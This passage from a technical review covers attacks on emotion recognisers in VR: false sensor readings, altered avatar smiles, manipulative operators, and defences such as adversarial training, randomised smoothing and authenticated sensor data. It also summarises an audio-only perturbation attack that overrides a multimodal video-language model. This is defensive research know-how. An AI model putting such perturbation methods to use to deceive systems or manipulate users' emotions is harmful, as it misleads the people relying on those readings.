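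A false reading in this exercise would change a graph, but the officer in the headset would not notice. The harm would come later, if a police force began using the graphs to decide who was fit for duty. A force might do this because the study found that officers with better de-escalation skills had healthier-looking patterns of heart rate variability. An attacker or a loose sensor could then make a competent officer look volatile. The video of the exercise would be fairer evidence because it shows what the officer did.

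A false reading could do a different kind of harm in a training system that acts on emotion. Under the training rule that Mousavi and colleagues describe, a learner persistently misread as anxious would get an easy course and perhaps a pass mark, and their weakness would show only in a real emergency. This harm is an inference, and discomfort ratings taken inside the headset would not detect it.

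Researchers could test some of these possibilities on *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a mixed-reality search-and-rescue exercise in which teams look for hostages in a virtual building while avoiding fire, gas and armed opponents. Experimenters can launch what Zhu and colleagues call cognitive attacks, which aim to mislead or overload the user without crashing the system. Some disturb the picture, for example by delaying or dimming it. Others give false information about virtual objects, secretly record head and eye movements, or slow down the network and the headset's processor.

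CAESAR does not estimate emotion, but players report during the mission how engaged they feel and how much they trust the system. An experimenter could therefore add a false emotion reading and look for effects on the wearer's performance and feelings.

The first experiment on the platform also shows that such effects are easy to misread. Twenty-two people played in pairs while the software delayed their display by a different amount on each of five floors. Surprisingly, the pairs rescued more hostages at the two longest delays, and players felt more engaged with any delay than with none. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teams changed strategy and started rescuing earlier.

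Practice is at least as good an explanation, because every team met the delays in the same order.

| Floor | Delay (milliseconds) | Average time per rescue (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 56 |
| 2 | 17 | 62 |
| 3 | 62 | 37 |
| 4 | 9 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |

Rescues were slow on the first two floors and fast on the last three, whatever the delay. The researchers doubt that familiarity explains everything, but the condition without a delay always came first, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of delay and familiarity. A test of false emotion readings would need to vary the order of conditions, since people also become calmer as a scene becomes familiar.

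### Altered faces in shared spaces

In a social VR space, a headset with face tracking can animate the user's avatar directly, without a model that classifies emotions. False face-tracking values affect other people first, because they see an expression the user never made. Researchers have tested this by altering smiles.

*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which 158 people talked in pairs through avatars on a screen. A camera tracked each person's face and converted it into 51 expression values, much like those from a Quest Pro. For some pairs, the software multiplied the smile values by 1.5, after a factor of 1.2 had made too little difference in a pilot study. The avatar still smiled only when the person did, but each smile looked bigger to the partner.

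People in the pairs with enlarged smiles felt more positive after the conversation than those in the pairs with accurate smiles. They also had a stronger sense of being with another person and described the experience in more positive words. More than 90% of participants did not notice the manipulation.

In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) used real faces. They arranged four-minute video dates for 31 single people, who had four dates each. Software slightly increased or decreased the smiles in the live video, sometimes in the same direction for both people and sometimes in opposite directions. People saw their partner's altered face but not their own.

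When the software had increased a partner's smile, participants rated how much that partner liked them about 0.33 points higher, after adjustment for differences between raters (standard error 0.13). Attraction was highest when the software increased both smiles, and was more than 0.55 standard deviations higher than on dates with one increased and one decreased smile, a medium-sized effect. Participants also rated the conversation more highly when both smiles were decreased than when one was increased and the other decreased, so matching itself mattered. None of the participants realised that the faces were altered, and their ratings of how much the partner smiled did not differ significantly.

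Both studies measured effects on strangers during short conversations, and the experimenters controlled the display. Neither study involved a VR headset or an attacker. It seems reasonable to expect similar effects in a headset, where the avatar may be the only face people can see.

Changing somebody's apparent heart rate has less predictable effects, and an attacker who raises it to spread alarm may not succeed. *Sharing Manipulated Heart Rate Feedback in Collaborative Virtual Environments* (Dey, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which pairs of people shared a virtual environment and received altered heart rate information. The alteration affected how scared and nervous participants felt. But when the displayed rate went up, they judged their partner to be in a calmer, more pleasant state, and real heart rates fell.

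A more serious inference is that bystanders might not intervene when somebody harassed a frightened user if false values gave that user a cheerful avatar. *Facial expression disclosure affects how people react to personal space norm violation* (Wagner, 2026) reports on research which found that face tracking influences reactions when someone comes too close in VR, though not in a simple way. The user's voice would still carry real distress if they spoke and nobody had altered the sound too. A mirror showing users their own avatar would help them notice a false expression, which participants in both smile experiments had no way to do.

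### Operators who read users correctly

Every harm described so far depends on a false emotion reading. A company that runs a VR service can also steer its users by reading their emotions correctly, and there is a good argument that this is the larger danger.

The operator can act on every user in every session without breaking into anything, and it has a commercial reason to continue. It can also tolerate a poor recogniser because it needs only a small average gain, whereas an attacker who wants to frighten one particular person needs the attack to work on that person. If an offer timed to the user's apparent mood raised the share of people who buy from 2.0% to 2.2%, no individual would notice, but a million users would make 2,000 extra purchases.

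The operator doesn't need to know what users feel to profit from emotion readings. It can try different responses to a reading of "bored" and keep the one that sells most, whether or not those users were bored. The old dispute about whether expressions reveal emotion offers users little protection from this.

If the results of the smile experiments carry over, a social platform could enlarge everybody's smile by half, and people would enjoy their conversations more and probably come back. Many users might welcome that if they knew about it. The researchers behind the dating experiment expect realistic face and voice filters to become common on social media. In the University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024), they warn that the effects on behaviour are largely unknown and suggest that clear ethical guidelines may be needed.

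On the other hand, an operator is identifiable and has something to lose. Regulators can inspect it, customers can sue it or leave, and the EU already bans some manipulative uses of AI. An outside attacker may be anonymous and may want to cause distress, whereas distressing users would be bad for most companies' business. Someone with a grudge could target the person most likely to be hurt, such as a patient with panic disorder, even if the attack would not work on anyone else.

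Whether the operator or an outside attacker is the larger danger depends on the use. In games and social spaces, it seems to be the operator, because small, profitable nudges to millions of people are easy to carry out and hard to see, while an outsider's attack is difficult and usually ends when the headset comes off. False readings are a greater concern in therapy and professional training. A clinic generally wants the same outcome as its patient, so an honest operator acting on a false reading may do more harm there than one acting on a correct reading. It would make little difference to the patient whether an attacker caused the false reading or the recogniser made the mistake on its own.

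## Training models to resist attack

A developer can prepare an emotion recogniser for attacks by adding attacked examples, with their correct labels, to its training data. Researchers have tried this method, called adversarial training, on models that use voice and EEG data. They have also built a facial expression model whose design makes it harder to fool, and have proved guarantees against small perturbations. All the experiments in this section used stored data and digital attacks, and none used signals from a VR headset.

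### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ until the loss is small on the training examples. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the most damaging permitted version of each example:

min_θ  (1/n) Σᵢ  max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε}  L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The attacker solves the maximum by finding the perturbation δᵢ that raises the loss most for each example i, while the developer solves the minimum by finding the parameters θ that keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, the software alternates between the two. It attacks a small batch of examples with a method such as PGD, then changes θ to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Because this changes the model, the software has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

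The five-value model that separated anger from disgust shows what this does to a recogniser. In a linear model, the worst perturbation lowers the score s of an angry face by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore tries to keep this worst-case score high:

s − ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₅|)

Training has to move weight towards readings that differ a lot between the two emotions. Making all the weights smaller would not help, because s would shrink by the same proportion. If one reading is only 0.03 higher in disgust than in anger, an attacker with ε = 0.02 can raise it by 0.02 in an angry face and lower it by 0.02 in a disgusted one, which reverses the difference. A hardened model does better if it ignores that reading, even though the reading is useful when nobody is attacking.

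Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered data. *FaceGuard* (2020), a study of identity checks, reports a drop from 99.13% to 98.27%, which nearly doubles the number of errors. Emotion recognisers may lose more accuracy, since they often depend on slight differences between expressions.

Adversarial training is also slow. Ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient calculations for every update, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. "Fast" adversarial training uses a single step, and "free" adversarial training uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the model. In tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) found that accuracy under a strong attack was 25.5% with the fast method, 26.5% with the free method and 28.9% with the full method. After training, a hardened model runs as fast as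 an ordinary one, which matters for a headset with limited computing power.

### Hardening voice models

Latif and colleagues, whose 2018 attack added café, meeting and station noise to speech, also tested an early defence that used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator removed noise from the speech features, while the discriminator learned to distinguish the cleaned features from those of clean speech. The recogniser then classified the cleaned features.

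On the FAU-AIBO dataset, the GAN cut the error rate from 63–69% to 35–38%, close to the 32% for speech without added noise. On IEMOCAP, it cut the rate from 66–70% to 46–49%, compared with 44% without added noise. Adding random noise to the training data lowered the error rate by only 3 to 11 percentage points. However, the GAN was trained on the same three background noises used in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the method works only when the exact type of attack is known, which limits its use as a general defence.

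In *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial training against FGSM. They used DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech in which 68 people express seven emotions, and evaluated their networks on speakers who were not in the training data. Their score is the average of the accuracies for the seven emotions. After ordinary training, their best network scored 83.6% on unaltered speech. With adversarial training at ε = 0.02, it scored 84.7% on unaltered speech and 80.6% under attack. At ε = 0.10, it scored 87.0% on unaltered speech and 71.6% under attack.

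Accuracy on unaltered speech went up, probably because the attacked copies gave the network more varied examples from a fairly small dataset. Copies with random noise did not bring the same improvement. Ren and colleagues also tried adding a penalty when the network's internal features for a clip and its attacked copy differed. At ε = 0.10, this raised accuracy under attack to 76.9% but reduced accuracy on unaltered speech to 83.3%. At ε = 0.08, accuracy on unaltered speech was only 65.3%, so the method was not very stable.

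The main limitation is that Ren and colleagues used only the single-step FGSM attack. Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset in *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*, but added PGD, with up to five steps, and DeepFool. They also tried randomly enlarging each spectrogram slightly and padding its edges before passing it to the recogniser. The table gives average accuracy across the seven emotions, in percent. Each adversarially trained model was tested against the type of attack it had trained on.

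| Attack | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, random resizing | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 92.8 | 95.2 to 96.0 | 94.6 to 95.3 |
| FGSM | 20.8 | 47.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| PGD | 10.0 | 41.6 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepFool | 3.0 | 71.3 | 2.0 | 72.3 |

Adversarial training worked well against FGSM and PGD, whose perturbations were limited to ε = 0.05. Its apparent failure against DeepFool is a misleading comparison because DeepFool has no fixed size limit. It keeps changing the input until the label changes, so it will usually succeed against any model. A better test would measure how much larger DeepFool's perturbations had to be after adversarial training.

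DeepFool also stops just after crossing the boundary between two emotions, so even slight resizing can push the clip back across it, which probably explains why random resizing helped so much. An odd side effect of combining both methods was that the model still mistook many clips, especially those of fear, for disgust after the DeepFool attack.

The 94% score applies to familiar speakers, because Chang and colleagues put recordings of every speaker in both the training and test data. Their design uses federated learning, which keeps each person's recordings on that person's device and shares only changes to the model. This could suit an app that adapts to its owner, but an app for speakers who weren't in the training data would probably have accuracy closer to the 84% that Ren and colleagues found on unaltered speech.

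### Hardening EEG models

Sartipi and Cetin designed a defence called INC-TSP for their EEG network, whose accuracy fell from 86% to 55% under PGD. The training perturbs the network's parameters as well as its input:

min_θ  max_v  (1/n) Σᵢ  max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε}  L(θ + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),  with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖

Here v is a temporary change to the parameters, and l stands for one layer of the network. Sartipi and Cetin set γ to 0.03, so v could be at most 3% of the size of the parameters in each layer. For each batch, the software first finds damaging changes to the EEG data, then adds v to the parameters to raise the loss further. It uses the gradient at this point to update the network, then removes v. This should produce a network whose loss stays low when its parameters change slightly. Such networks often do better on new data, which in EEG work usually means data from a new person.

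The table shows accuracy on the three emotions in SEED, for people whose data the network had not trained on.

| Training method | Unaltered data (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 55 |
| Adversarial training | 88 | 81 |
| INC-TSP | 93 | 91 |

These figures probably overstate the protection. As described in the section on EEG attacks, each PGD step was larger than the total perturbation allowed. Under an L2 limit, INC-TSP also scored 91% against ten-step PGD but only 85% against single-step FGSM. Ten well-chosen steps should do at least as much damage as one, so either PGD was badly tuned or the two attacks had different limits in practice. Under an L∞ limit, accuracy against ten-step PGD was 82%.

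The remaining errors may also be more serious. Under a 20-step attack, the hardened network labelled 11% of sad recordings as happy, while the ordinary one labelled none that way. An adaptive loop designed to comfort sad users might have worked better with the ordinary network, whose only error on sad recordings was to label them neutral. The evidence is shaky, though, because the percentages for neutral recordings in the same breakdown add up to 116%.

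A 2026 method starts from a different idea. Duan, Wang and colleagues, in *Data Distribution Evolution for Robust EEG Emotion Recognition with Limited Data Resource*, train a model on a family of data distributions close to the original one:

min_θ  max_{μ: D(μ‖μ₀) ≤ ρ}  E_μ[ L(θ, x, y) ]

The original distribution is μ₀, D measures how far another distribution μ lies from it, and ρ is the greatest distance allowed. E_μ means the average over data drawn from μ. Adversarial training limits the change to each recording, while this method limits the change to the dataset as a whole. The software cannot solve the problem exactly, so it moves each recording through five small steps. Leaving out two correction terms, one step is

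x ← x + β ∇ₓL + √(2β) z

where β is the step size and z is random noise. The gradient makes the recording harder to classify, and the noise makes the training data more varied. The model then learns from both the original and the altered recordings. Duan and colleagues also tested a version that gives the changes momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one.

The method helped with accidental faults, such as badly connected electrodes. For new people in SEED, its error rate on corrupted recordings was between 48% and 51%, compared with 52% to 56% for other ways of adding varied training data. It offered much less protection against deliberate attacks. Under PGD with a limit of 0.02, its best accuracy on SEED was 22.4%, which was higher than the other methods' 16.7% at most but lower than the 33% or so expected from guessing. Its best accuracy was 8.6% with a limit of 0.1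 and 13.7% under the C&W attack.

Duan and colleagues describe this as strong resilience, but an attack that leaves a model scoring well below chance has still succeeded. They also did not compare the method with ordinary adversarial training, the obvious alternative.

The 91% for INC-TSP and the 22.4% here are not directly comparable. Duan and colleagues attacked the EEG signal, which has 12,400 values a second. Sartipi and Cetin attacked 310 summary values a second, so there were far fewer small changes to add up. INC-TSP was also trained on examples from the same kind of attack it was later tested against.

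INC-TSP's rise in accuracy on unaltered data is unusual for EEG. According to *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024), earlier studies found an evident drop after adversarial training. ABAT addresses this by reducing the differences between people's recordings before training begins:

R = (1/N) Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ,  then  Xᵢ ← R^(−1/2) Xᵢ

Each recording Xᵢ is a grid with one row for each electrode. R describes how strongly the electrodes' signals vary, alone and together, averaged over N recordings. The second step makes this average the same for everyone, which removes those individual differences before the model is trained to resist attacks. The ABAT study reports that both accuracy and robustness improved.

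*PAT* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a new user who supplies a small set of labelled recordings, and reports improvements on five EEG datasets. An attacker who tampered with that initial set could distort R and therefore every later reading. The VR film system that measures a viewer's resting face has the same kind of weakness.

### A face model based on an image generator

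For faces, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, achieved good results without training on any attacked pictures. Their model, EmoDC, adapts Stable Diffusion, software that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. To classify a face, EmoDC adds known noise to the picture and estimates that noise once for each of seven descriptions, such as "a photo of a disgusted facial expression". It chooses the emotion whose description gives the smallest error:

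label = the c that minimises ‖n̂(x_t, t, c) − n‖²

Here n is the noise the software added, t sets how much it added, x_t is the noisy picture, and n̂ is the estimate for description c. Dong and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can learn to rely on a few incidental details, whereas an image generator has to account for the whole picture.

Without extra training, Stable Diffusion recognised only 26% of the expressions in RAF-DB, a collection of photographs from everyday settings. Dong and colleagues raised this to about 90% by training the model to make its error for a wrong description at least 1% larger than its error for the correct one. They then compared EmoDC with three leading ordinary classifiers on 3,068 test photographs. The table shows the percentage that each model labelled correctly.

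| Model | No attack | Square | Pixle | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0 | 69.6 | 38.6 | 16.5 |
| POSTER | 92.1 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| POSTER++ | 92.2 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 26.1 |
| EmoDC | 89.2 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 72.3 |

Square and Pixle are black-box attacks. Square alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that work, while Pixle rearranges pixels. APGD is a white-box version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. EmoDC's accuracy was about three percentage points lower without an attack, but much higher under every attack.

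The attacks were weak, however. Dong and colleagues allowed Square only 50 queries for each picture, whereas the photo-filter attack described earlier used about 1,500. They limited APGD to an L2 size of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel picture, a change of that size would move each value by less than a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The comparison is still informative because changes this small were enough to ruin the ordinary classifiers, but it does not show how well EmoDC would resist larger ones.

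EmoDC takes 29.5 milliseconds per picture on a powerful desktop graphics card, while the other models take 5 to 15. That is just fast enough for a camera taking 30 pictures a second, but a headset has a much weaker processor. The researchers also did not test faces with the upper half covered, or face-tracking values, which would need a different kind of generator.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

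Once a developer releases a defence, attackers can study it and change their methods. A test that uses only attacks designed for undefended models is therefore little guide to how long the protection would last. In a good test, the attacker knows how the defence works and has tried to get round it.

For adversarial training, a well-tuned white-box attack is usually enough, because the defence consists entirely of changes to the model's parameters and the attacker's gradient takes them into account. A defence with an extra stage needs an attack that includes that stage. Against a GAN that cleans the speech, for instance, the attacker would compute the gradient through both the GAN and the recogniser. Against random resizing, the attacker would look for a perturbation that works on average:

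g = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, Tⱼ(x), y)

Each Tⱼ is one random way of resizing and padding the spectrogram, and g replaces the usual gradient in PGD. The system that Chang and colleagues tested allows at most 175 combinations of size and position, so an attacker could average over all of them. Against EmoDC, the attacker would average over many samples of the added noise.

Some defences also make the gradient misleading without making the model safer, so PGD fails even though damaging perturbations exist. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, helps expose this problem by combining several methods that need no manual tuning. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes AutoAttack as one of the most widely trusted tests of robustness.

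None of the emotion studies in this section reports an attack designed to defeat its own defence. The tests of the GAN used the same background noises as its training. Chang and colleagues appear to have computed their perturbations before adding random resizing, so accuracy under DeepFool may fall below the reported 72% if the attacker expects the resizing. Dong and colleagues used general-purpose attacks and did not average over noise.

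Ren and colleagues, Sartipi and Cetin, and Duan and colleagues used white-box attacks on defences that only change the model's parameters, which is a fairer test in principle. But Ren and colleagues used only a single-step attack, and Sartipi and Cetin's PGD settings were doubtful. Duan and colleagues included both PGD and C&W attacks on the full EEG signal. Their tests seem the most demanding of the three, and they produced the worst results.

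### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids some of this uncertainty because its guarantee covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks not yet invented. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the standard version, which works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and uses the label the classifier gives most often. A small perturbation cannot change how often each label appears by much, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

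If p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the label is guaranteed not to change within an L2 distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The procedure in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) returns no answer when p is one half or less.

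Suppose a recogniser uses 63 face-tracking values, and the software adds noise with σ = 0.1 to 1,000 copies of them. If the recogniser labels 920 of the copies "anger", the true share is at least about 90%, with 99% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128. An attacker could change one value by up to 0.128, or all 63 by up to 0.016 each, without changing the label.

The same radius allows a much smaller change to each value when the input is larger. Spread evenly over the 33,408 values of the three-second spectrogram described earlier, it would allow each to change by only 0.0007. A guarantee for a spectrogram also does not automatically apply to the sound wave it was computed from.

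Smoothing takes a lot of computation when it runs a model on 1,000 copies of each input. EmoDC would need about 30 seconds per picture if it processed the copies one after another. A logistic regression model on 63 face-tracking values could process them almost instantly, so smoothing may be more practical for headset face tracking than for pictures.

The noise also reduces accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The guarantee does not ensure that the label is correct. If the recogniser labels concentration as anger, smoothing may make that error more stable. The guarantee also covers only small changes, so it does not protect against an attacker who can replace the readings completely. This is one reason *Position* (2025) states in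 its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

*RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) extends smoothing from labels to numerical outputs, such as estimates of valence and arousal on continuous scales. The method calculates how large a perturbation can be while the output stays acceptable with a chosen probability.

A search found one guarantee of this general kind tested on emotion data. It comes from *MMCert* (2024), a defence for models that combine several types of signal. The defence classifies random subsets of the input's basic elements, such as pixels, and counts the votes. The guarantee depends on how many elements the attacker changes in each signal, not on how much each one changes.

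As a simplified example, suppose a recogniser classifies random sets of 10 frames from a 100-frame clip, and each set counts as one vote. If an attacker alters three frames, about 73% of the possible sets contain none of them, so the attacker can change at most about 27% of the votes. If "happy" had 80% of the vote before the attack, it would still have at least about 53%.

The researchers tested *MMCert* on multimodal emotion recognition and on finding roads in images, and report that it gave much stronger guarantees than an earlier method designed for a single type of signal.

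The defence would help against an attack that corrupts a few frames of a live stream, but not against a universal perturbation that slightly changes every frame.

### Users who do not want to be read

Adversarial training works the same way whether the person changing the signal is an intruder or the user, so a recogniser that resists attackers also resists people who use photo filters or background tones to hide their feelings. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the ordinary model correctly labelled 21% of the clips altered with FGSM, while the adversarially trained model correctly labelled 90%. This improvement helps a therapist who relies on the reading, but it also removes most of the protection for someone trying to keep their mood from an advertiser.

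*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) notes that the same kind of perturbation can deceive a security check that identifies people by voice or protect a speaker's privacy. It examines software that removes these perturbations and tries to restore the original speech. In one scenario, the people removing them have the program that created them, so they can train on pairs of original and altered recordings. A company could do the same with any publicly available tool for hiding emotion.

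Adversarial training does not always overcome protective perturbations. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a way of altering recordings so that others cannot use them to clone the speaker's voice. Earlier protections could fail when the cloner used adversarial training with larger perturbations than the protective ones. *SafeSpeech* reports that its protection, tested at limits of 4/255 and 8/255, held against adversarial training at every limit tried from 0 to 16/255. This result may not apply to emotion recognisers because, unlike voice cloners, they do not have to learn from the protected recordings.

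Robustness and privacy are easier to combine when the user wants to hide something other than emotion. One version of the EEG method by Chen and colleagues adds a fixed perturbation to each person's training recordings, which makes it hard for a model to learn who they are. The recordings remain useful for the intended task, and the researchers harden the final model with adversarial training. A VR developer might use a similar method to train an emotion recogniser without exposing the identities of the people who supplied the data. The method would not help someone hide their emotions, because the hardened model is trained to detect them.

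A recogniser that uses randomised smoothing can return no answer when the vote is split. A user could add enough noise to split the vote, and the software would record no emotion instead of a false one. This would work only if the company accepted the missing answer and did not switch to a recogniser that always gives one.

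## Checking the readings and limiting what the system does with them

Even a hardened recogniser makes mistakes, so a developer may want protection that still works when the model is wrong. The system can compare readings from several signals, secure the data sent to the model, and limit how much the scene changes in response. The European Union's AI Act will require some such precautions from the end of 2027.

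### Comparing face, voice and body

The simplest way to combine signals is to run a separate recogniser on each one and compare the results. Suppose the recognisers for the face, voice and heart each score arousal from 0 (calm) to 1 (excited), and a frightened user's scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. An attacker who forces the face score to 0 lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.53, but the median, or middle score, falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. If the attacker controls only one signal, the median stays between the other two scores.

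Taking the median helps only when the unaltered scores are close together. If the voice score is 0.3 and the heart score is 0.9, an attacker who controls the face score can put the median anywhere between them. If the user isn't talking, only two scores remain, and there is no way to tell which one is false.

Signals can disagree for many reasons even when no one has tampered with them. Skin conductance takes a few seconds to respond, and heart rate rises when someone stands up. People also control their faces, as the viewers in *FRAME VR* did when they tried to hide what they felt.

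Recognition errors add to the disagreement. Shin and colleagues' pulse sensor put users in the right quadrant of valence and arousal 65% of the time. Suppose a hypothetical face recogniser, used alongside it, is right 70% of the time on the same quadrants, and the two make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong answers. They agree when both are right (0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5%) or when both make the same mistake (0.35 × 0.30 ÷ 3 = 3.5%). An alarm that responded to every disagreement would therefore go off on 51% of readings with no attacker present.

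Counting disagreements over a longer period would work better. If an attack made every face reading wrong, the disagreement rate would rise to about 88%. Thirty readings would then produce about 26 disagreements on average, compared with 15 without the attack. But real readings are not independent, and someone who smiles when nervous might produce 26 disagreements in an ordinary session. The software could learn each user's normal rate beforehand, although an attacker could then tamper with that calibration. This check is a proposal, and the figures only illustrate the problems it would have to overcome.

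Many developers combine the signals instead of comparing a separate answer from each. Some train one model on all the signals and let it learn how much to rely on each, while others train a network for each signal and merge the outputs. *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (2022) merged an image network and a voice network without further training, and tested the result on RAVDESS, the acted English recordings used in some of the voice attacks. When the researchers severely perturbed the images, the merged model sometimes did worse than a network that used the voice alone. Their own merging method usually improved accuracy under noise and attack, but not on clean data.

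Other designs try to adjust the weights as conditions change. Lee and Cho, in *Multimodal emotion recognition in the wild*, estimate which moments of each signal are informative and give those moments more weight. Their method made several models more robust to corrupted data. Yu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Dual-Branch Transformer for Affective Computing*, train a model to rely on the voice when the face is missing. These designs suit a covered face or a noisy microphone, but a deliberate attack is harder to handle because the perturbed signal is still present and the model may treat it as very informative.

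### An attack through sound alone

The most detailed test of how one false signal affects a combined model comes from outside emotion recognition. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that use a video's picture and sound to answer written questions about it. They changed only the sound. With full knowledge of the model, they computed a single ten-second perturbation and added it to every clip, repeating it for the clip's full length.

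The researchers tried six aims for the perturbation, first separately and then together. The table gives the results for their main model, VideoLLaMA2, on multiple-choice questions. The success rate counts only questions the model answered correctly before the attack. The last column gives the power of the added noise as a multiple of the original sound's power, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

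| Aim of the perturbation | Success rate (%) | Relative power of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3 | 14 |
| Change the model's internal states | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| Scramble the model's attention | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| Draw attention away from the picture | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Draw attention towards the sound | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Change the output of the audio encoder | 89.1 | 1.5 |
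| All six together | 96.0 | 4.2 |

The combined attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Random guessing would score higher on any test with 25 or fewer options per question, so the model did not simply ignore the sound and use the untouched picture. The false sound seems to have overridden the picture or stopped the model from giving usable answers.

These results look less alarming given the noise levels in the last column. The most successful attack added noise with about four times the power of the original sound, and even the quieter attacks added noise about as strong as the sound itself. The researchers call some of the distortion low, but they used automatic measures and no human listeners. A person in the room might well notice the noise, though nobody may be listening to the audio a headset sends to a server.

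The 96% figure also applies to only one model and one kind of question. On questions about musical performances, the combined perturbation succeeded only 13.8% of the time. For the other two models, the study reports success rates only for attacks meant to make the correct answer less likely, and these were about 5% and 4% even when the attackers knew the model. Many of the questions also required both sound and picture, whereas an emotion recogniser with good face and heart data might need the voice less.

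Hussain and colleagues made all the changes digitally and tested no defences, but they suggest future work on checking whether the signals agree. Their experiment is evidence against trusting a model merely because it uses several signals, but not against taking the median of separate recognisers' outputs, which limits any one signal's influence.

### Spiking networks

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Emotion Recognition With Spiking Transformers*, changed the network itself. Their recogniser uses the face, the voice and text, but no body signals. It combines a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with artificial neurons that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells. In its usual form, such a neuron builds up a charge u over time and outputs a spike s only when the charge reaches a threshold V:

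u(t) = λ u(t − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(t)

s(t) = 1 if u(t) ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ are the inputs, wᵢ are their weights, and λ is the share of the old charge that remains at each step. The charge drops back after a spike. If the threshold is 1 and the charge is 0.80, a perturbation that adds 0.05 does not change the output, because the neuron still does not spike. This is one reason to hope that spiking networks will resist small changes.

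But if the charge is 0.98, the same perturbation produces an extra spike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that neurons close to their threshold are the main limit on the robustness of directly trained spiking networks.

Chen and colleagues report gains over baseline models under FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method and PGD attacks. The reported gains are 3.60% to 4.01% in one set of comparisons and 7.03% to 13.73% in another. Their value depends on the starting point, since a rise from 70% to 84% might make a recogniser usable under attack, but a rise from 10% to 24% would not.

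All three attacks also need a gradient, and a spike, like a decision tree, provides almost none, so attackers have to replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* that vanishing gradients make this kind of test unreliable. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from attacks that failed to find damaging perturbations. Square, which Dong and colleagues used on their face model, would be a useful check because it doesn't need gradients. The design is also meant to save energy, which would help in a headset whether or not it resists attacks.

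### Protecting the data before the model

The vibrating motor and the SHAP detector described earlier are meant to reveal an attack in progress, and researchers have tried both on people wearing headsets. Keeping false data from reaching the model requires other measures. The measures below are proposals for emotion readings, based on how the attacks work.

A wristband could authenticate each reading it sends. The sensor and the headset would share a secret key K, and the sensor would attach a short tag to every reading x:

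tag = MAC(K, n, x)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation that is practically impossible to reproduce without the key. The number n goes up by one with each reading. The headset repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the tags differ. An attacker on the wireless link could neither alter a reading nor replay an old calm one, because the old tag belongs to an old value of n. This would protect the heart-rate data in the manor game during transmission. It would not stop sensor injection, since the sensor would attach a valid tag to a false reading, or prevent a malicious library inside the app from changing the data after the check.

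Headsets and their servers already use related measures. Anjum and Mahmud describe signed firmware, which makes it harder to replace the software that runs the sensors, and encrypted connections in which the headset and the server each prove their identity. They found that more than 70% of the countermeasures they reviewed lacked a standardised risk evaluation, and that almost none dealt with detecting attacks or recovering from them after prevention had failed.

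Processing the data on the device removes the network as a point of attack. The Quest Pro already does this with data from its face cameras, mainly for privacy. On-device processing offers no protection from malicious software on the headset, and it favours small models over large ones such as EmoDC, the face model built on an image generator.

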